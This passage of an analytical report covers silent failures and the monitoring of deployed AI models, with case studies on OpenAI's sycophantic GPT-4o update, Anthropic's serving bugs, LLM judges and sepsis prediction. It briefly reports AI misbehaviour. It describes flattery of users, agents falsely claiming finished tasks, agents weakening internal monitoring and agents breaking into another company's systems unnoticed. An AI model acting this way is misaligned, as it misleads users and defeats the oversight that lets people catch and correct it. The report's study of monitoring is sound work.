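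Ordinary faults can also change how a model behaves. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, note that a silent memory error can corrupt a model's weights and make it systematically misclassify inputs. To a user, this would look like bad training. Comparing the damaged weights with a clean copy would immediately reveal the memory error, whereas a training fault would be in both copies.

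Developers can use written text to correct learned behaviour. Many AI products begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Engineers can edit the prompt in minutes, but they can't be sure how the model will respond to the new wording.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

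OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

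Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours whichever answer has the higher weighted total.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes each shift the weights by 0.1. Either change alone would leave the honest answer ahead of the flattering one, but together they put the flattering answer ahead, even though no single weight is a mistake.

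Before the launch, OpenAI measured the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It ran safety tests, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It also gave the new version to a small number of people in an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions. The results generally looked good. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy, because its release process included no test for it.

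Another weakness of the A/B test was that it judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers users preferred, and a similar signal had probably helped cause the fault. A model that has learned to please its users will tend to do well when those users grade it, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was sound.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

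The formal tests did not detect the fault, but the people who approved the launch had also heard from testers that something seemed odd. They were a little like FirstEnergy's operators when a neighbouring company telephoned. In OpenAI's defence, experienced testers may find something odd in many releases that turn out fine, and OpenAI does not say how often that happens. It has since committed to blocking launches on such qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. This will probably delay some harmless updates, but that seems reasonable when an update reaches hundreds of millions of people within two days.

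In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good outage report, but for "an AI personality bug". The comparison is apt, but engineers writing an outage report can often identify the line of code or setting that failed. OpenAI could only list several changes that "may have played a part", and it removed the fault by withdrawing the whole update, including any parts that worked well.

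### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had almost the opposite problem that August. Users complained about worse answers, but the cause lay in the software and servers that ran the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
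- From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. Thai characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault by accident, and engineers removed it because they believed they had solved the original problem.

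Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company was not running quality tests continuously on its live systems, but has since promised to do so.

Small faults are also hard to see in a test score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If the routing error affects 0.8% of requests, the score falls by 0.16 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. It would take about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the usual random variation. If the error affected 16% of requests, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and 1,000 questions would probably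 be enough to detect it, provided they were routed the same way as real requests.

Users noticed the problem first, in early August, but Anthropic initially found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. By the time it opened an investigation in late August, the reports were contradictory. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, while the rest saw no effect from this bug. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too. Such uneven effects are an example of what Huang and colleagues call gray failure. Privacy controls, which restrict when engineers can read conversations, made the reports harder to investigate.

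The next table compares the two cases with UBS's changed label on the five points.

| | UBS's changed label | OpenAI's update | Anthropic's bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where was the fault? | In one label | In the combined effect of several training changes | In routing, a configuration and a compiler |
| Did the same input always trigger it? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Could a correction be confined to it? | Yes | No, OpenAI withdrew the whole update | Largely, once engineers had found the causes |
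| Was there ground truth? | Yes, the wire's currency | Only a judgement about what is too agreeable | Yes for the bugs, such as which token was most probable |
| Could it return? | Yes, if someone changed the label again | Yes, with later training | Yes, removing an old workaround exposed a hidden fault |

Anthropic's bugs were rule faults, yet the compiler bug could affect a prompt on one request and not on the next. Its behaviour also depended on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Whether a fault recurs on the same prompt is therefore a poor way to tell rule faults from faults in learned behaviour, at least when the rule fault is in software that runs a language model. The fault's location is the best way to distinguish them, but an operator usually learns the location only after an investigation.

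A quicker check is to run the same weights on a trusted set-up and compare many answers. If the answers improve, the fault lies in the software around the model. Small differences prove little, because, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains, the programs that train a model and those that serve it should be mathematically identical but can produce different outputs for reasons such as numerical precision. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open AI models and publishes software for training them.)

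### A wrong gradient behind a normal loss

The training bug in Bajaj's account of evaluation blindness was an ordinary coding error that could have led to learned faults. It was in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and involved GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. An optional penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

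The model changes during training, so it may be learning from answers that a slightly older version wrote. Another option corrects the penalty for this by multiplying each token's penalty by the ratio of the token's probability under the current version to its probability under the older one. Under one setting, the software instead used a single average ratio for the whole answer.

Developers watch the loss, a number that training tries to reduce by using the gradient to adjust each weight. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* shows how the gradient could be wrong while the loss looked normal. If token t has penalty kₜ and ratio rₜ, the corrected penalty for an answer is the sum of rₜ × kₜ. In the simplest set-up, the model hasn't changed since it wrote the answer, so every ratio is 1, and so is their average. The correct and the faulty code then compute exactly the same loss.

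The gradient depends on how the ratios would change with the weights. For a two-token answer with penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, the total is 0.6 in both versions, so a chart of the loss at that step could not reveal the difference. Through the ratios, however, the correct code pushes down the first token's probability with strength 0.1 and the second's with strength 0.5. The faulty code uses the average, 0.3, for both, so it pushes too hard on the first token and too weakly on the second.

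Bajaj writes that the bug affected any GRPO run that used ratios for whole answers. The code suggests that it affected fewer runs, because the developer also had to turn on the penalty and the correction, and all three settings are off by default. The recipe for whole-answer ratios in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the penalty to zero, which avoids the bug. The number of affected runs is unknown but was probably small.

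The damage is unknown too, since Bajaj does not compare models trained with and without the error. Two other papers suggest that training can tolerate similar inaccuracies. *On the Theory and Practice of GRPO* (2025) removed such ratios from GRPO entirely and got comparable performance, though its experiment concerned the part of the calculation that rewards good answers, not the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) shows that GRPO's usual penalty is itself a biased approximation, though the bias can weaken control over drift or cause instability. The TRL case is solid evidence that a normal loss curve can hide a wrong calculation, but much weaker evidence that the error made any model behave badly.

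Correcting the code also did not fix models that developers had already trained with it. Coinbase could rerun its repaired rules on past transactions, but a developer with an affected model would have to repeat at least part of its training.

### Nineteen silent incidents out of 36

Bajaj also collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company reports and the press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that people discovered the failure only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review.

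| Class of failure | Incidents | Silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, such as misleading benchmarks | 5 | 5 |
| Drift in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure, such as outages | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 19 |

All five evaluation failures count as silent by definition, because the class includes only cases where the measurement itself was broken. Of the other 31 incidents, 14 (45%) were silent. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the overall 53% would run from about 37% to 68%.

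These cases are not a random sample, and the bias could go either way. As with the bank cases, undiscovered failures are missing, which lowers the apparent share of silent failures. But a fault that an alert catches within minutes rarely leads to a lawsuit or a news story, which raises it.

Some of the cases are of little use for understanding learned faults. The dataset includes the Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software, and a leak of confidential data through ChatGPT by employees of the electronics company Samsung, which was a human error. Bajaj sorts failures by the part of the system involved, so the data can't be used to determine whether learned faults are silent more often than rule faults.

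The labels also depend on judgement. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj presents the case as a clear example of a failure that set off no alert, but the published sample of the data lists its detection as "delayed", not silent. A second expert, Mukund Pandey, independently classified 20 of the incidents by class of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but nobody other than Bajaj checked which incidents were silent.

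Bajaj argues that the finding is robust because the share is 52% after adding 14 composite incidents. However, Bajaj constructed these composites from anonymised company cases, so they are not independent support. The data does show that silent failures of AI products are easy to find in public records, but 53% is not a usable estimate of how common they are.

### Flat accuracy by design

Bajaj also cites a simulation from *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026), but calls its results empirical data. Over five simulated weeks, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity score of its output fell from 0.20 to 0.03. Pandey set the accuracy range as an input and generated 100 outputs for each week, using 20 categories of content in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. The diversity score is the number of categories divided by 100,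 so it fell because Pandey reduced the number of categories.

The simulation is still a fair illustration of what average accuracy can miss. A system that recommends videos could suggest the same three kinds to everyone and still predict clicks as accurately as before. Pandey also describes a real recommendation system that became repetitive while its standard metrics stayed healthy. Users browsed less, and the team confirmed the problem only after one to two weeks, when it measured diversity. The paper gives no figures for the drop in browsing.

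Pandey recommends monitoring entropy, a measure of how evenly outputs spread across categories, as an early warning, but it barely worked in the simulation. Entropy rose slightly, from 0.965 in the first week to 0.973 in the fourth, even though the number of categories in use fell from 20 to eight. The published values fit a calculation that divides by the highest entropy possible for the categories still in use, which hides the loss of the others. Dividing by the maximum for all 20 categories every week would have given about 0.68 in the fourth week and 0.32 in the fifth. The flaw in this calculation is as easy to locate and correct as a rule fault, although the measure was meant to catch a learned one.

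## Checking whether the monitoring of a deployed AI model works

A company that runs an AI model can watch for changes in the model's inputs and outputs, ask people to label some of its answers, collect complaints, and use a second model to score the first. The results of any of these checks can look normal while the model gives bad answers, so the company has to know which faults each check can detect.

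### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data that goes into or comes out of a model. To detect it, software stores a profile of the data from a period when the model worked well and compares it with the current data. For a chatbot, the profile might include the topics of the questions and the length of the answers. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares each category's old share b with its new share a:

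PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ).

The population stability index (PSI) is zero if nothing has changed. A hypothetical online shop uses a model that answers 10,000 questions a week, 80% about bills and 20% about refunds. The model gets 2% of the bill questions and 10% of the refund questions wrong. The shop has set a drift alarm at a PSI of 0.2.

| What happens | Bills | Refunds | PSI | Alarm | Wrong answers |
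| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A normal week | 80% | 20% | 0 | No | 360 |
| More questions about bills | 95% | 5% | 0.23 | Yes | 240 |
| More questions about refunds | 50% | 50% | 0.42 | Yes | 600 |
| The shop shortens its refund period and nobody updates the model | 80% | 20% | 0 | No | 1,360 |

Whether a drift alarm goes off does not establish whether the model is causing harm. When customers ask more about bills, the alarm goes off even though they get fewer wrong answers than usual. When the shop changes its refund period, 60% of the refund answers become wrong, but the alarm does not go off because the customers' questions and the model's answers have not changed.

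Drift detection is still useful because it takes little effort and needs no ground truth. An alarm gives the shop a good reason to check some answers, and in the third row that check would find a real problem. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes the same trade-off in hospitals, where indirect monitoring can miss drift that matters to patients and direct monitoring needs outcomes that may not be available. Ordinary software monitoring helps even less, since a model's performance can decline while its processor and memory use look normal.

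### Human labels and complaints

Reviewers who know the new refund period would find about 14 errors in 100 random answers, instead of the usual four. Like checking a random sample of payments, this can reveal unexpected faults, but it takes time and easily misses rare ones.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a way to reduce labelling costs by combining a few human labels with many labels from a model. The basic idea is to use the human labels to correct the model's average error. If a model marks 5% of 10,000 answers as wrong, but in a random 500 of them it marks 6% and people mark 8%, its estimate is about two percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 7%. In the paper's test on a question-answering model, the false alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit of 15%. A more accurate labelling model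 gave more precise estimates, but errors in the human labels carry over into the correction.

Collecting complaints takes less work and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. A customer who asks for a refund on day 20, after the model promised 30 days, will probably complain when the shop refuses. But people complain only about faults they notice and dislike. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of ChatGPT, and a customer who is wrongly told that a refund has gone through may not check for weeks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) found that people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier incidents in one AI agent system.

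### What experts told NIST

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report defines monitoring as any measurement of an AI system after its release. NIST's AI centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for companies, researchers and evaluators. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from a handful that its own specialists recommended and following their citations. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop participants' statements into six categories of monitoring.

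| Category | Question | Examples of the problems recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift; a lack of good ground truth |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for people? | Little research on how people and AI systems affect each other |
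| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply to it? | Little tracking of violations of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

Some gaps apply to every category. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods and better ways to share information about incidents. They also mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure to release products quickly. One participant said it is often unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. Another expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which would bias the feedback. How to balance automated monitoring with human checks remained an open question.

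The report is a good list of what practitioners worry about, but it contains no failure rates. A problem that came up often in the workshops may be common, or many people may just worry about it. Other reviews don't provide failure rates either. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how companies put AI principles into practice, selected from 2,590 search results and some further candidates. Many of these studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested it in realistic use.

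### Using a second model as the monitor

People can't read millions of conversations, so many companies use a second language model, which researchers call a judge, to read them. The company gives the judge a transcript and a description of what counts as a fault, and it returns a verdict or a score. A judge can detect faults that are visible in the text, such as a rude answer, but it can't reliably detect faults that depend on facts outside the transcript.

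Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often judges detect what the paper calls false success, where an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. The main data came from a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. After each run, a program compared the database with the correct final state, so the ground truth didn't depend on anything the agent wrote. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those the agent's closing message claimed success. Advani identified these claims by matching phrases, and a human check of 200 failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

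Five judges read the transcripts under several prompts. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, its recall was 13%. A simple classifier trained on labelled runs, using counts of words and short phrases, had a recall of 72% at the same flag rate.

The two recall figures come from tests with different shares of false successes. The published precision and recall imply that almost half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. If 7% of runs were false successes, the judge would have a recall of about 15% and a precision of about 11%. Flagging the same number of runs at random would give a recall of 10% and a precision of 7%. The large gap in recall would therefore remain, but the judge's published precision of 58% would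 badly mislead anyone planning a live monitor.

The judges did poorly mainly because they gave too much weight to confident language. They rated a run as more successful if its closing message claimed success, whether or not the claim was true. Removing that message raised the best judge's AUC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and adding the full task specification did not help further. These judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the program that compared the database with the correct state needed no judgement, and Advani recommends such direct checks where mistakes have serious consequences.

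On other tasks, judges flag too many cases. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested language models on simulated money laundering. A conventional trained model had a precision of 84.8% and a recall of 56.8%. Most of the language models had much higher recall, but they flagged nearly three times as many transactions as were actually illicit, so their precision could be at most a little over a third, even with perfect recall.

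False alarms matter especially when a company uses a judge to estimate how common a rare problem is. If 0.1% of posts break a platform's rules, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce an estimate of about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a live system whose developers adjusted the judge's prompt mainly to reduce false alarms. They released each measurement only after comparing the judge with the majority vote of three people. They also send people a random sample of items every day to check whether the judge has become less accurate.

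### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge model may share the faults of the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It understated the accuracy of more accurate models because it marked some of their correct answers as wrong.

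For example, a model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions wrong, and its judge would get 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, the judge would be wrong on about 20 of the model's 200 errors and would choose the same wrong option on about seven of those. It would miss those seven, for a recall of 96.5%. If instead they share 60 wrong answers, recall falls to 70%, even though the judge is just as accurate.

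Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge, and these persisted in more capable versions. Both papers compared judges with each other, not with the model they scored, so a judge from another company could still be somewhat better than one from the scored model's family.

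A panel of judges has the same problem. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 test items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

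If people check only the cases that at least one judge flagged, they won't find the ones that every judge missed. Capture–recapture has the same problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) also notes it in searches for relevant papers, where the recall figure can leave out records that every method overlooked. People therefore also need to label a random sample of cases.

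### When the judge changes

Companies often replace a judge with a newer version but keep the old prompt and threshold. The table shows three ways this can go wrong for a monitor that raises an alert at a score of 7 or more. Cases A and B are harmful, and C and D are not.

| Case | Old judge | Scale shifts | Order changes | Scores collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (harmful) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
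| B (harmful) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C (harmless) | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| D (harmless) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If all the scores shift down together, the company can lower the threshold to 6 and flag the same cases as before. If the order of the cases changes, no threshold flags both A and B without also flagging C. If every case gets the same score, any threshold flags either all of them or none.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguished these three faults and tested for them by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and most of this difference was a shift in scale. The direction of Gemma's change was uncertain. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

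The Mistral failure would have been easy to miss. The software returned a valid score every time, and its written justifications were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked the new version to list defects without scoring, its lists still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. It also scored code reviews normally, so a test on a different task might have passed. They recommend testing a new judge before it goes live by having it score known examples from the company's own task, which takes about 200 calls.

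Other studies found similarly large changes. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of conference papers that Claude Opus and Gemini accepted was 52 and 53 percentage points lower in newer versions than in older ones. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. If a monitor became this much stricter, its analysts would notice the increase in alerts, but an equally large change towards leniency would look like a week with little suspicious activity.

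A newer version of a model isn't reliably a better judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that graded essays. Agreement with human graders clearly improved after two updates and clearly worsened after two others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successively larger Qwen models and successive MiniMax releases, and found a robust improvement only between the smallest Qwen model and the next. Noticing such changes requires giving both versions the same essays, even though *LLM Judges as Raters* calls version updates "loud".

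If live scores suddenly fall, the monitored model may have become worse or the judge may have changed. To tell these apart, a company can keep a fixed set of transcripts with human labels and have the judge score them regularly. If those scores change, the judge has probably changed. If they stay the same while the live scores change, the cause is more likely the monitored model or its users. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a statistical method for this problem by giving a judge a stricter prompt or replacing it with a smaller model.

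Stored transcripts do not show whether the judge still receives live activity or whether its alerts reach anyone. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its AI agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Measuring a judge's recall with seeded cases

A company can use seeded tests to measure a judge's recall. Suppose the company from the earlier example adds an agent that processes refunds, and a judge checks its work for failed tasks. Testers prepare 200 seeded failures. In 160, the agent's message mentions an error, and in the other 40 it confidently reports a refund that never happened.

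| Kind of failure | Seeds | Flagged | Recall | Share of real failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The message mentions an error | 160 | 152 | 95% | 40% |
| The message claims success | 40 | 6 | 15% | 60% |
| Total | 200 | 158 | 79% | |

The company could report a recall of 79%, with a 95% range of about 73% to 85%. But 60% of the agent's real failures are confident claims, so the monitor's recall in live use is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 15% = 47%. Adding more seeds in the same proportions would not correct the estimate. With 2,000 seeds, the range would narrow to about 77% to 81%, still far above 47%.

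Testers tend to write obvious failures because they are easiest to think of and label, but real failures that have gone unnoticed are usually less obvious. The company can make its seeded failures more realistic by recreating confirmed failures from its own records, with the details changed. It should report recall for each kind of failure and weight the results by how common each kind is. It can estimate those weights from a random sample of labelled runs, but the estimates will be rough if failures are rare.

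Even with the right weights, 40 seeds give only a rough estimate of recall on the hardest cases. Six flagged out of 40 is consistent with a recall from 7% to 29%, which puts the overall figure between about 42% and 55%. Most of the next seeds should therefore be confident false claims. The testers also need harmless cases that resemble failures, since a judge that flags everything would have a recall of 100%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for model-based monitors, measures both missed cases and false alarms for this reason.

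Even when a monitor does well on deliberately planted failures, a company can also wait a long time for confirmation that it works in live use. The automatic observer in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* looks for output that seems plausible but is wrong. It did well on past incidents and deliberate sabotage, but raised no alerts in 12 days of live use. People found no such failures in that time either. The trial therefore showed that the observer didn't raise many false alarms, but gave no evidence that it would catch a real failure.

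### Predicting sepsis in hospitals

Clinical prediction offers better evidence on deployed models than most fields because hospitals can compare a model's alerts with what later happened to the patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

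In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier results of 33% recall and 12% precision at the usual thresholds. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

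According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and wasn't wrong. The researchers considered those codes too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A model can therefore do well against one definition of the outcome it predicts and poorly against another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results also varied between hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

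In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version outperformed the first at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But the threshold needed for a recall of 60% ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. At a recall of 60%, precision was only 13% to 26%.

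The 60% recall figure also leaves out some patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no count yet. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, recall there falls from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of them without an alert, but a hospital still has to count them to know the model's coverage.

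More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the critical study. Formal plans for checking such models also seem rare. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI products approved by the US regulator included plans for monitoring after release.

### When treatment changes the outcome

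A useful alert leads to treatment, which can prevent the outcome that the model predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that the more harm a model prevents this way, the worse it appears to perform when judged by outcome data.

A hypothetical model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent deterioration in 30 of the 50.

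| | Without treatment | As recorded after treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 50% | 20% |
| Recall | 71% | 50% |

A hospital that looked only at the recorded figures might switch off a model that had saved 30 people. Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back. Here, (20 + 30) / 100 gives the original precision of 50%, and (20 + 30) / (40 + 30) gives the original recall of 71%. The method worked well in their simulations. Its weak point is the estimate of 30, which requires the hospital to know how well the treatment works and account for every other difference between treated and untreated patients.

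A hospital could avoid relying on that estimate by withholding alerts about randomly chosen patients, but this might endanger them. AI companies have a similar problem, because a monitor that blocks a harmful answer also prevents the complaint that would have confirmed the alert.

A stable score can be misleading too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still predict their outcomes well. If a model wrongly predicts that some patients won't respond to treatment, doctors may treat them less, and their poor outcomes will then seem to confirm the prediction.

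Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who does not have sepsis, and the records will then show a correct prediction. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed the same after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests this effect was small.

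The share of unflagged patients who deteriorate is 20 in 900 in both columns of the table, because alerts do not affect the care of patients who never trigger one. This makes the share attractive for a hospital to track, but for sepsis it depends on doctors recognising the cases the model missed. If neither the model nor the doctors suspect sepsis, nobody orders the tests, and the patient is recorded as correctly unflagged.

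## Which lessons carry over to AI monitoring, and what the law requires

Banks and most companies that run AI models, unlike hospitals, rarely find out whether an alert was right. Lawyers have therefore started to draw lessons for AI from the failures at banks.

### From a bank's rules to AI

Four weeks after the Bank of America penalty, Crowley and Priamursky of the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote about it for managers of private investment funds. Their argument has four steps:

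1. Bank of America's monitor followed fixed rules that people could read.
2. It still failed for nearly seven years.
3. The reasoning of AI tools is harder to validate.
4. AI tools therefore carry even greater risks.

The first step is probably right, although the two lawyers say it is unclear whether the bank also used AI. The second step needs more care. FinCEN's findings cover seven and a half years, and the 20-point threshold in Event Processor stayed in place for 71 months of that period. For at least 44 of those months, the bank had the test results from April 2020 and didn't act on them, so more readable software would not have shortened that time.

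Firm B supports the argument better. The extra condition in its bond rule sat in readable code for several years, and nobody noticed it.

Even so, the fourth step follows only if readable logic does some good, because otherwise a bank would lose nothing by replacing it with a model nobody can read. At Firm B, readable logic helped with the repair. Once the compliance team knew an alert was missing, programmers could look for the condition that had blocked it. They could not have done this if a model had learned the fault from data.

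Readability has less effect on how quickly people notice a fault. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days because users could see the flattery, while Firm B's fault lasted for years because nobody sees a missing alert. When the monitor is itself an AI model, its faults are hard to notice because they cause missing alerts, and hard to read because they are learned.

Crowley and Priamursky also warn that one analyst's decision can become a standing instruction to the system. This concern is stronger for AI. A bank can list past clearances and delete the wrong ones. But if it trains a model on its analysts' past decisions, a wrong clearance changes the model's weights, and nobody can list the alerts that clearance now suppresses.

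A bank may still do better to replace its old rules with a trained model, even if the model is more likely to have a hidden fault. Suppose a rule-based monitor has a recall of 40%, and at any time there is a 5% chance that a hidden fault has halved it. A trained model has a recall of 60% and a 20% chance of such a fault. The average recall is 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 20% = 39% for the rules and 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% for the model. The model is four times as likely to be faulty but still catches more crime on average. A bank can make this comparison only if it has measured both monitors, so whichever it uses, it should test the monitor and name someone who must respond to the results.

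### Which tests still work

The need to verify a monitor's coverage carries over to AI monitoring almost unchanged. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, and that the company learned of the breach a week later. A monitor can fail to raise an alert because it never received a record of the activity or because it classified the activity as harmless. Comparing the number of agent runs with the number of transcripts the monitor received would help distinguish these explanations.

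AI companies have to change two things. First, they should take the counts from a system that the agents can't reach, because an agent, unlike a payment, may be able to alter the records or the monitor. Second, they have to include their internal tests. A company that checks every customer conversation but none of these tests could report 98% coverage even though the missing 2% contains the agents with the fewest safeguards.

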